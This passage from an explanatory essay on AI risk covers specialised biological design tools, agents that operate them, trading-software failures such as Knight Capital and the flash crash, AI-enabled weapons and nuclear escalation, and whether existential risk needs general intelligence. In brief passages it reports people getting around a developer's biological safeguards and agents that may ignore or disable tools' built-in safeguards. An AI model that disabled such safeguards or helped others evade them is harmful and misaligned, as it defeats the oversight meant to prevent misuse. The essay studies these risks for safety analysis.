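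A developer can reduce this problem by writing some thresholds that don't name a field. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could replace large groups of leading scientists, or make them much faster, in any field where quick advances might be hazardous. This could cover a weapon that nobody has invented yet. But it would mostly identify systems with very broad research abilities, and a specialised system could be dangerous in one unlisted field while falling far below the threshold.

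An analyst can use definitions by effect to find missing thresholds. Using Critch and Krueger's three abilities, for example, the analyst might check how quickly a system could copy itself and how well it could manipulate people, even if no existing rule mentions either. The analyst can then turn each answer into something to test. This approach will still miss some dangers, mainly in general-purpose models, but fewer than copying last year's list would.

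### Humanity as a unit of measurement

Critch and Krueger's phrase "at least as impactful as humanity" seems to reintroduce the human comparison they wanted to avoid. Karnofsky's definition also involves a comparison with humans, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions were human achievements.

However, these comparisons concern results, not abilities. We measure engines in horsepower even though they don't resemble horses, and a system could likewise change the Earth as much as humanity has without resembling a person in any way. There is an even better reason for the second half of the definition of prepotence to mention humanity. People would have to stop the system, so a risk analyst needs to know whether they could.

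The comparison is still vague because nobody has a formula for adding up humanity's effects, which include clearing forests, warming the atmosphere, building cities and driving many species to extinction. Two analysts could disagree about whether a system that changed the oceans but left the land alone had done as much as humanity. This resembles the problem of weighting different abilities in an intelligence score, although it matters less in extreme cases. Critch and Krueger treat any system that would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans as automatically prepotent, so no one would have to calculate its other effects.

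A more practical difficulty is the high standard. An AI system that killed a million people before engineers shut it down would not be prepotent, and probably not transformative in Karnofsky's sense either. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad, not because they consider smaller disasters acceptable. An analyst concerned with smaller disasters can lower the required size of the effect and still ask whether people could stop it in time. For a program that controls a chemical plant, this means finding out how quickly an error could release poisonous gas, and how long the operators would need to notice and close the valves.

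## How dangerous are specialised models in biology and chemistry?

Models that design proteins, genomes and drugs are the strongest test of whether a narrow system very unlike a human can be a serious hazard. They do one kind of job, pursue no goals of their own and cannot hold a conversation. In experiments, some have proposed molecules that appear highly toxic or written the genome of a working virus. Turning such a design into a weapon would still take much more work, and people disagree about whether the danger comes from the model, its user or a general-purpose model that operates it.

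### A skill with no human version

A biological design tool is a specialised model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological material. Smith, Rose and colleagues call these tools "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. Chemists use similar models to look for small molecules that might work as drugs.

These models usually take as input a string of letters that stands for a protein or a stretch of DNA, or a description of a molecule. Some return a prediction. The survey *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of a model that predicts from a virus's genetic sequence whether drugs would still work against it. Other models return something new, such as a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a protein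 shaped to attach to a chosen target. Models that write new DNA are the most recent kind. CAS, which indexes chemical research, found only 10 publications about them among 88 on genome design, and half of those 10 date from 2025 or later.

These models learn from data that scientists have collected over decades. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. A genome language model learns by predicting what comes next in a DNA sequence, much as ChatGPT learns by predicting what comes next in a text.

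The useful comparison for a genome model is with the laboratory experiments and older software it replaces. Asking whether it has reached the 90th percentile of skilled adults makes little sense, because people have no natural ability to read or write genomes. A biologist can compare a gene with known genes, but can't tell by looking at several thousand letters of DNA whether they would make a working virus.

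Two American reports define AI differently, which affects whether biological design tools count as AI. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by a committee of scientific advisers, uses wording very close to the OECD definition that Krafft and colleagues recommend, so the tools easily qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes AI as systems that act in ways "commonly thought to require human intelligence". It lists protein analysis as a use of AI, but also describes AI working "in conjunction with" biological design tools, which makes the tools sound separate from AI.

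### Forty thousand candidates

In the best-known demonstration of the danger, from 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a model that normally helps a company find new drugs. Such models propose molecules and score them, giving lower scores to those that are likely to be toxic. The researchers reversed this, so that predicted toxicity raised the score. The model produced about 40,000 candidates within six hours, as Suuberg (2022) recounts in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*.

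Some of the candidates were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for cancer drugs. Nobody synthesised any of them. The researchers meant their paper as a warning and left out the operational details. The project began as a thought experiment, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), published by King's College London, one researcher's university.

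The model could already predict toxicity, because drug designers need to avoid it, so Urbina and colleagues did not have to train it to do harm. A harmless purpose is therefore poor evidence that a system is harmless. By Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, the search was as powerful as before, and only the ranking of outcomes had changed. The model also needed no knowledge of people, politics or weapons.

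But the experiment is weaker evidence about the molecules themselves. The candidates included known agents, so some of the predictions were right, but a prediction about an unfamiliar molecule could easily be wrong. The figure of 40,000 also sounds more alarming than it is, because a laboratory would need a very long time to make and test even a small fraction of the molecules.

Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the fear unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. This objection is serious, since a poisoner could use an old agent with well-documented effects, and a new one would increase the risk only if it had some advantage over existing agents. But the objection doesn't apply to how easily the researchers redirected the model, which would matter just as much in a field with few or poor existing weapons.

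### Sixteen working viruses

Later research moved such designs from the computer to the laboratory. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used models to generate the complete genomes of bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They released a first version of the study in 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

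The researchers gave the two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, a well-studied phage as a template. Its genome was the first DNA genome ever sequenced, in 1977. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the models generated roughly 300 potential genomes, and that 16 of them, about 5%, produced viruses that could infect *E. coli* bacteria. Some killed the bacteria faster than the template did. One used a protein only distantly related to the template's version, so the models had done more than make small changes to a known genome.

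Even a 5% success rate was enough here, because a laboratory can try 300 designs and keep the ones that work.

The study provides much less evidence about viruses that infect people. The researchers chose phages partly because they are harmless to humans, and left viral pathogens out of the training data. Phage genomes are also small. A review of the first version on PREreview praised the laboratory work but criticised the lack of baselines, such as the number of working phages a simpler method would have produced from the same template. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much the models contributed. Patrick Cai, a geneticist at the University of Manchester, was more impressed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, he says the significance "extends far beyond phages", because the models seem to be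 learning general principles of how genomes work.

It is also debatable whether these models are narrow. Epoch AI classes Evo 2 as general-purpose, alongside large language models, because it can do many jobs in biology. But it takes in and produces only genetic sequences, and it couldn't follow a simple instruction in English. It has one large family of related skills. Someone who thinks danger requires breadth could fairly point out that the most striking result came from some of the broadest biological models.

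### From a design to a weapon

The National Academies' committee asked in March 2025 how much AI tools added to what people could already do. It considered three possible misuses:

| Misuse | What AI tools could do in early 2025 | Likely scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Designing simple biological molecules, such as toxins | Design new ones and redesign existing ones | Local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Perhaps predict a few specific features, with too little data for more | Potentially an epidemic or pandemic |
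| Designing a virus from scratch | Nothing: no tool could do it, and no suitable training data were known to exist | Potentially an epidemic or pandemic |

The tools were therefore most useful for misuse involving toxins, which would do the least damage. A toxin harms the people who come into contact with it, but they can't pass it on as they could a virus.

The phage study doesn't refute the bottom row, though it makes the row look dated. King and colleagues worked from a template, and the committee was mainly concerned about viruses that could spread among people. To design one, a model would have to predict how the virus interacts with the human body and passes from person to person, and the committee thought the data for this were scarce. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, described only "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools in its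 review for spring 2026.

Even a perfect design can cause harm only after someone synthesises it, tests it, produces enough of it and delivers it to victims. The committee found that AI helps most with ideas and design, and does not necessarily make the physical work easier. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes that AI-generated designs may not work. Synthesis also gives defenders an opportunity, because companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders. American policy places this duty on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe reports that Microsoft researchers found AI-designed protein sequences could get past existing screening software, which led to better detection methods (Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*).

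How much a design tool helps an attacker depends on the later steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack has five steps (design, synthesis, testing, production and delivery), and an amateur has an independent 10% chance of succeeding at each. The amateur would complete the attack once in 100,000 attempts on average. A tool that raises the chance of a good design to 90% would make success nine times as likely, but still only about 1 in 11,000. Suppose a well-equipped laboratory also has a 10% chance at design, but a 90% chance at each of the other steps. The same tool would raise its chance of completing the attack from about 7% to 59%.

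The real probabilities are unknown, and the steps are not independent, since a bad test result can send a designer back to the start. But the example suggests that a specialised tool is most dangerous when used by people who can already do all the other steps. Few people can, and most of them do not want to hurt anyone.

The committee also thought that new training data could give early warning of new abilities. AlphaFold was possible only because biologists had spent years building a shared collection of protein structures. The committee therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy. For example, if researchers assemble a large collection of data linking viral genomes to how viruses spread, officials should start checking whether new models can predict a virus's spread from its genome. This check doesn't depend on a model's general intelligence or size.

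### Many tools, few safeguards

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the most systematic assessment of which tools deserve concern. They identified 1,131 biological tools and scored 57 of the most advanced on their maturity, their availability and the abilities someone could misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 "Red", for high concern, and another 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case review.

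The 57 tools were selected from the most capable in a full set of 1,131, which came from 76 countries. The share rated Red, nearly a quarter, therefore can't be generalised to all biological tools. The ratings are also expert judgements about potential misuse, not measurements of harm. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the Red tools are open source, so anyone can download them and their developers can't take them back.

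Few developers take precautions. Epoch AI examined 1,196 biological models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. This figure includes the leading large language models, 95% of which had safeguards. Only 1.4% of the other models did. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, gives a similar figure of 3% for 375 tools.

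Some of the models without safeguards don't need them, such as those that predict whether a patient will respond to a cancer drug. The percentages may also be too low, because Epoch AI used language models to extract most of its data from papers and may have missed some safeguards. There are probably few false positives, since its staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard. More troublingly, safeguards can be easy to remove. For example, Evo 2's developers left certain viruses out of its training data, but if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), other people can train it further on the missing data.

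Specialised models also take relatively little computing power to train. Epoch AI found that training used at most about 10²⁴ operations for the models it had estimates for, and that data limited progress more than computing power did. The definition of a frontier model that starts at 10²⁶ operations would exclude all of these models, including any with a Red rating.

### Blaming the user

The title of Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* expresses a common reply, that the hazard is the human being. The drug-discovery model had no intent to poison anyone, and it proposed toxic molecules only because Urbina and colleagues set it up to do so.

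A specialised model can be a hazard even though it has no intentions and the blame for any misuse lies with the user. Safety engineers count a tank of chlorine as a hazard because of what it could do if someone opened the valve. The National Academies' committee also separates capability from intent, mainly so that fear of misuse doesn't hold up useful research. Models that could be misused can help to design vaccines and treatments, which make people less vulnerable.

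An analyst can judge how dangerous a specialised model is by comparing what a user could do with it and without it. The potential for misuse is too broad a test, because a malicious person can misuse almost anything, including spreadsheets and search engines. A spreadsheet adds very little to a poisoner's abilities, while a model that suggests toxic molecules adds more, though perhaps not much for someone willing to use an existing poison.

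It would also be unwise to rely on knowing what users intend. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around safeguards on its models, including biological safeguards. These people were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

### When an agent runs the tool

Others think the real danger lies in general-purpose AI. Most biological tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the data, type commands, write small programs and interpret the results. An amateur who can't do this gets little from a tool, however powerful it is. An AI agent, which combines a general-purpose model with memory and access to software, might do it all for them.

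Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked seven LLM agents which tool to use for a given job, such as designing a protein. Many scored close to 80%, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out for themselves what kind of tool it needed.

The researchers then had agents operate two tools, one that makes predictions about viral proteins and one that designs proteins. The agents could do simple tasks with both, but most couldn't do them reliably, and success depended on the protein. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological information didn't consistently help, so even an expert might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told.

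The leading commercial models also refused many requests, or their filters blocked them, particularly on tasks involving viruses. This explains some of the low scores, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the realistic questions. These practice tasks don't show that an agent could help anyone design a weapon. Lee and colleagues conclude only that agents can manage the early stages, which might be enough to lower the expertise a user needs.

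In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, expects that the combination could let less skilled people use existing abilities and let experts achieve things that would otherwise be impractical. An agent could also help with work outside the tool, such as planning experiments or ordering tasks. If an agent in the invented example doubled the amateur's chance at each of the four steps after design, from 10% to 20%, the overall chance of success with the design tool would rise sixteenfold, from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 700.

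The specialised tools matter as well as the general-purpose model. In these tests, the agents chose and operated the tools, but the tools did the predicting or designing. An expert can also use a tool without an agent, as King and colleagues did. The tools with Red ratings would be available to people with the right training even if there were no agents.

Assessing only the tool would be just as misleading, because it would miss the risks that agents add. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or restore abilities that its developers had removed. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards.

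An analyst cannot always divide the danger between a specialised tool and the agent that uses it. Suppose that amateurs complete a harmless practice task in 1% of attempts without help, 2% with the tool, 5% with the agent and 40% with both. The tool's developer could truthfully say that the tool adds one percentage point, and the agent's developer could say that the agent adds four. Together they add 39, which is 34 more than the sum of their separate effects, and those 34 points cannot be attributed to either product alone.

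A definition for risk analysis should therefore count the tool, the agent and the combination as three systems, each with its own capability profile. Critch and Krueger's definition of an AI system is broad enough to allow this, and it doesn't require analysts to decide whether the combination is narrow or general.

It isn't obvious who should test agents with these tools. The Frontier Model Forum says that its members can monitor how their own agents use biological tools, but not the tools in general. Universities make most of the tools, usually without assessing the risks before release. Seven agents and 1,131 tools also make 7,917 pairs, which is far too many to test. Starting with the 13 Red tools would reduce this to 91 pairs, but an agent can use several tools in one project, and each new agent would add 13 more pairs.

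## How can speed, copying and control make a specialised system dangerous?

A protein-design model is a hazard because it is good at its task. Other systems can cause harm with hardly any skill if they act faster than people can respond, run as thousands of copies with the same fault, or control something destructive, such as a missile. None of these dangers requires broad intelligence. Losses from speed are well documented, but the evidence about weapons is mostly projections.

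### Faster than anyone can react

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that machines can outperform people on a limited range of tasks without being more intelligent, because they work much faster. People may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, too late for criticism to help. Wiener compares them to a driver who reacts only after his car has hit a wall. He therefore rejects the argument, common in the 1950s, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, so machines will always remain under human control.

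An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener gives the example of ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be healthy but he can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position.

The stockbroker Knight Capital had a similar problem on 1 August 2012. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, investigated and traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

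Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Until 2003 Knight used a function of the router called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left its code in place. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg would still stop once an order was complete.

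In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code responded to the same order marker that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

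The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It eventually lost over $460 million, just over $10 million for each minute of trading. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

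Knight's staff had plenty of signs that something was wrong. Before the market opened, they received 97 emails from an internal system about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled", but nobody treated such emails as alerts. Senior staff saw enormous positions building up as soon as trading began. These went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. They could have disconnected the router at any time, but had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

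An automatic limit that stopped the router after one minute would have kept the loss to about $10 million, assuming losses built up at a steady rate. In the risk equation, the exposure came from the router's direct connection to the market and to Knight's money, and the vulnerability came from the missing limits. The same faulty program would have lost nothing if Knight had connected it to a simulated exchange. The router's skill had almost nothing to do with the size of the loss, since it was doing its job very badly and a much more capable router with the same connection and no limits could have lost just as much.

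### Programs that react to one another

Knight's loss started with a mistake in one firm, but programs can also cause trouble when they follow their instructions exactly. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, investigated it together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their main findings to September 2010.

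Markets were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value depended on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program's target was to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the target for the next would be 900. If volume rose to 50,000, the target would rise to 4,500.

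This rule makes some sense if high volume means many willing buyers. But much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's finding that these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, nearly half the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were passing the same contracts back and forth. The selling program's rule did not distinguish this from real demand, so the extra volume made the program sell faster.

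The disruption spread to individual shares. The joint report by the SEC and the CFTC counts over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices over 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. By the end of the day, the main indices had recovered to about 3% below the previous day's level.

Again, very little of the harm came from the selling program's skill. It followed a rule that fits in one sentence, and someone testing it in isolation might well have found nothing wrong. The danger depended on the size of the sale and on which other programs were trading at the time.

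### Was any of this AI?

Knight's router and the fund's selling program were simple trading programs. Regulators described no learning in either, and few people would call them intelligent. They are evidence about automation, and only indirectly about AI. But if programs this simple could do so much damage, an AI system in the same position wouldn't need any special skill to do as much.

An AI system could also be harder to repair. Investigators found the piece of old code that caused Knight's loss, but a neural network may contain no such piece. Its weakness may also show up only in situations nobody has tried, as with the Go program that lost its rings of stones.

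Whether Knight's router counts as AI depends on the definition. The OECD definition that Krafft and colleagues recommend might include it, since the router made decisions to meet an objective that people had set. Critch and Krueger's definition certainly would, since it covers any automated decision-making unit. Schuett would object that definitions this broad also cover thousands of programs that need no attention.

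A risk analyst can avoid this argument by recording how fast a system acts and what it can do without anyone's approval, whether or not it counts as AI. This information would have been far more useful at Knight than a measure of the router's intelligence. It would still be useful if a firm replaced a simple router with one that learns. An analyst who looked only at the new router's skill might find it better than the old one and miss that it, too, had no automatic limit.

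### One fault in many places

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so the old Power Peg code began handling the marked orders on all eight servers.

Copying a program also copies its flaws, so many systems can fail at once. If 1,000 hospitals use unrelated programs to calculate drug doses, and each program has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, about ten hospitals will have a failure in a typical year, and almost never more than 25. Other hospitals could take their patients. If all 1,000 hospitals use copies of one program with a hidden flaw, there may be no failures for 99 years and then 1,000 at once. No hospital would then be left to take patients, even though the programs are equally capable in both cases and the average is still ten failures a year.

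An attacker also has to find a shared flaw only once. The Go expert who beat KataGo learned the trick from games against one copy of the program, and it worked against another copy on a public server.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider what would happen if malicious software could adapt. They classify possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the harm, and argue that researchers have paid too little attention to narrow AI. A narrow system can be superhuman in one field, and they think it could be extremely dangerous if that skill can hurt people.

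Turchin and Denkenberger's main example is a computer virus with some elements of AI. It might search for security flaws, write emails that trick people into installing it, and adjust itself to different types of hardware. The damage would depend on how many machines it reached and what those machines controlled. To cause a global catastrophe, a virus might have to infect a vast number of household devices, but only a few systems that control nuclear weapons. They thought few computers at the time could directly harm people, but expected cars, robots and connected appliances to change this.

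Turchin and Denkenberger mention two large outbreaks of ransomware in 2017, WannaCry and Petya. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment. These outbreaks didn't involve AI, but they show that software can spread quickly to many machines, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect future viruses to be more sophisticated. They also imagine ransomware that uses the money it collects to pay people to spread it and write new features for it. This idea is pure speculation, but such a program could gain abilities that it couldn't develop itself.

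AI can already find unknown security flaws. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found them in a well-protected browser and operating system. But Astra is a general-purpose model, and finding flaws doesn't show that it could spread unaided across the world's computers. Turchin and Denkenberger's virus isn't especially narrow either. It uses language, deceives people, models its surroundings and adapts to unfamiliar machines, which is a wider range of abilities than a chess program or a protein-design model has.

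A system whose copies share a flaw needs less intelligence to be dangerous than an adaptive virus does. Nearly all the additional harm from a shared flaw comes from the number of copies and what people use them for, whereas the harm from an adaptive virus also depends on its skill, which determines how many kinds of machine it can reach.

Turchin and Denkenberger define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation. They concede that a virus affecting only one type of target, such as aircraft or home appliances, would not cause extinction. They think extinction would require many viruses at once, or a single virus designed to do as much damage as possible and able to affect almost all computers.

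### Software that aims a weapon

In November 2020, attackers killed Iran's top nuclear scientist with a machine gun that an operator controlled from more than 1,000 miles away. Commands took over a second and a half to arrive, and the gun reportedly used AI to correct for the delay so the operator could hit a moving target. This very narrow skill, which would be harmless in a video call, can be lethal when it is used to aim a gun.

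Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke describe this case in their chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). They ask whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions over a period of minutes to several years.

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human operator. A 2017 survey found 49 deployed systems with this ability. In 2021 a United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made drone had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. Harm on this scale is terrible for its victims but falls far short of a million deaths.

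The usual proposal for how autonomous weapons could reach that number is a swarm of small, cheap drones carrying explosives. Maas and colleagues report a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If each drone costs $100 and half of the attacks succeed, an attacker needs 200,000 drones, costing $20 million, to cause 100,000 casualties. Aguirre doubles the cost to $40 million to allow for delivery. At the same rates, a million casualties would require two million drones and $400 million.

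Money is therefore not the main obstacle, but Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough suitable drones. They cite a 2019 forecast that armed forces and other buyers would purchase only about 2,000 attack drones worldwide over the following decade, although people bought around five million consumer drones in 2020. That forecast predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and may be a poor guide to what factories can now produce. Maas and colleagues warned that a motivated state could increase production, but in 2023 they thought a catastrophe from swarms alone was unlikely in the near future. Turchin and Denkenberger also expected swarms to cause instability rather than a global catastrophe on their own.

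The explosives do the killing in a drone swarm attack, but the software also makes a large difference, because without it an attacker might need a pilot for every drone. Recruiting 200,000 pilots and keeping them secret is much harder than copying a program 200,000 times. A swarm combines a narrow skill, recognising and reaching a target, with copying and control of a weapon.

Attackers can also cause a lot of harm with little force by targeting critical infrastructure. Armed groups in the Yemen conflict used drones against oil pipelines and airports. Maas and colleagues consider attacks on nuclear power plants, shipping canals and internet connection points, whose effects could spread across a region or the world. But they point out that such attacks don't seem to require autonomous weapons. AI would make the greatest difference if it enabled an attack that people could not otherwise carry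 out.

### Around nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues consider AI around nuclear weapons much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe than drone swarms, because nuclear weapons can already cause one. They cite an estimate that 100 nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, because smoke would block sunlight and reduce harvests. Researchers dispute the climate models behind such estimates. Whatever the true figure, the harm would come from the warheads and the smoke, and a computer program could affect it only by making a nuclear war more or less likely.

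The simplest way to make a specialised system dangerous would be to let it order a missile launch. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once officials switched it on in a crisis, it was meant to launch the country's missiles semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

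In 2023, Maas and colleagues saw little sign that states wanted to fully automate launch decisions. American defence officials had said that a human would always take part. Full automation was also technically difficult because there were too few reliable images to train a system to recognise targets such as mobile missile launchers.

In 1960, Wiener thought that learning machines might one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. They could not learn this from real wars, because enough wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity, so their makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning a game didn't match what the country actually wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that would win the game but destroy the country.

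Software can also make nuclear war more likely without any control over the weapons. Maas and colleagues discuss several ways this could happen:

- AI could speed up a conflict, so that leaders have less time to decide and are more likely to make a mistake.
- It could fail in a supporting system, such as an electricity grid or a computer that supplies intelligence.
- It could help someone spread false information during a crisis.
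- It could help an attacker break into the systems that control nuclear weapons. A third country might do this to provoke a war between two others.
- It could guide underwater drones that track submarines carrying nuclear missiles. A state that could find all its enemy's submarines might be tempted to strike first.

A system's danger does not depend in any simple way on its skill. An unreliable warning system may raise a false alarm, while a submarine tracker is dangerous because it may work very well. Even a system that does not work can be dangerous if people believe it does. If leaders wrongly think an enemy's drones can find their submarines, they may feel pressure to launch their missiles before losing them.

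There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so these are all projections. But Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer errors were one of the main causes of past near misses, and that quick human intervention prevented war. They cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm.

### When people can't just switch it off

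A sceptic could fairly object that the documented harms were local and that people stopped them. Knight mostly lost its own money, although 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while it did over half of the trading in them. The flash crash was largely over by the end of the day. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that people could switch off vulnerable machines during a virus outbreak, and that antivirus companies could prepare if AI viruses developed gradually.

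SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a statement from a Singapore conference on AI, takes the opposite view, claiming that AI abilities in narrow domains "could already lead to societal-scale catastrophic risks", without AGI. But it doesn't name the abilities or give an example. None of the documented cases here comes close to that scale, so the sceptic is right about what has happened so far.

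The objection is weaker as a prediction, because it assumes that somebody has prepared a way to stop the system. Since 2011, the SEC had required brokers to have controls on their access to the market. Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, but the review never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't check whether others could fail in a similar way.

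A safeguard may also cover only part of the market. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the shares of several companies, including Procter & Gamble and the consulting firm Accenture. The futures exchange operator CME Group explains that these shares kept falling because orders went to other trading venues, which may have had fewer buyers and may not have coordinated fully with the New York exchange. Accenture's shares briefly traded at one cent, even though the futures market was already recovering.

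The Nasdaq exchange announced that it would cancel all trades at prices more than 60% from the normal level. Exchanges can often repair harm in this way because a trade is a record they can delete. Nobody can undo an explosion, so the history of trading accidents is a poor guide to systems that control weapons.

Switching a system off can also do harm. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that power generation, transport and food production once worked without computers but increasingly depend on them. A government that shut down computers infected by a virus might leave people without food, heating or medicine. It would have to weigh that harm against the damage from the virus, and might delay until both were worse.

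Some decisions also allow very little time. Knight had 45 minutes and technicians who worked with the router, but its first attempts to find the fault failed. Leaders who receive a warning of a nuclear attack may have only a few minutes. Requiring a human to approve every launch would help only if that person had enough time and information to doubt the computer, as Petrov did.

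## Do the gravest risks require general intelligence?

The gravest risks from AI, usually called existential risks, are those that could end humanity's future or permanently ruin it. Knight Capital's router posed no such risk. Many researchers who accept that narrow systems can do serious harm still think only a much more general system could do harm on an existential scale.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes of this kind:

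- Extinction means that no living humans remain.
- Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to get it back.

A disaster that killed billions of people would not be existential in this sense if the survivors could rebuild and still run their own affairs. People live all over the world, depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt. Anyone who argues that AI could cause an existential disaster therefore has to explain how it would start and also why nobody could stop it or recover from it.

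### Why a narrow system might fall short

A narrow system usually depends on people for everything outside its own task. A protein-design model can't order DNA, run a laboratory or pay for electricity, so it stops being dangerous when the people who do stop using it. People can also work around such a system. If a program that balances a power grid goes wrong, engineers can operate the switches by hand, and the program's skill at balancing electricity doesn't help it stop them.

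A narrow system also can't plan against countermeasures outside its field. People could disconnect it, jam its signals, destroy its hardware or evacuate a city, and if all of these failed, they could invent something else. A system that could defeat only one of these measures would have to do its damage before anyone tried another.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask why programs such as AlphaGo, which play far better than any person, pose no existential risk. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like. To threaten anyone, it would have to take into account that its results also depend on factors such as its electricity supply and its opponents' psychology, and then act on this. Müller and Cannon call this stepping out of a frame, where a frame is whatever counts as relevant to the problem,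 and consider it an important part of general intelligence.

Bostrom ties his deepest concerns to superintelligence for a related reason. A system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain would leave them no field in which to outwit it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes a 2002 passage in which Bostrom worries that we might give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate us, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He also argues that a superintelligence would protect itself and acquire resources whatever its final goal was.

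Kasirzadeh links existential risk to AGI and superintelligence rather than to capable narrow systems, but only because influential researchers and companies such as OpenAI discuss it in those terms. She adds that the usual picture of a sudden catastrophe would be the same if a narrow system with extremely dangerous abilities caused it. Her choice of terms therefore reflects usage in the literature and doesn't imply that narrow systems are safer.

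The physicist who calculated the cost of a drone swarm makes a fuller argument. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, considers "human-level AI" a poor definition of AGI, because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines AGI instead by a combination of three properties:

- Autonomy is the ability to act independently.
- Generality is broad scope and adaptability.
- Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks.

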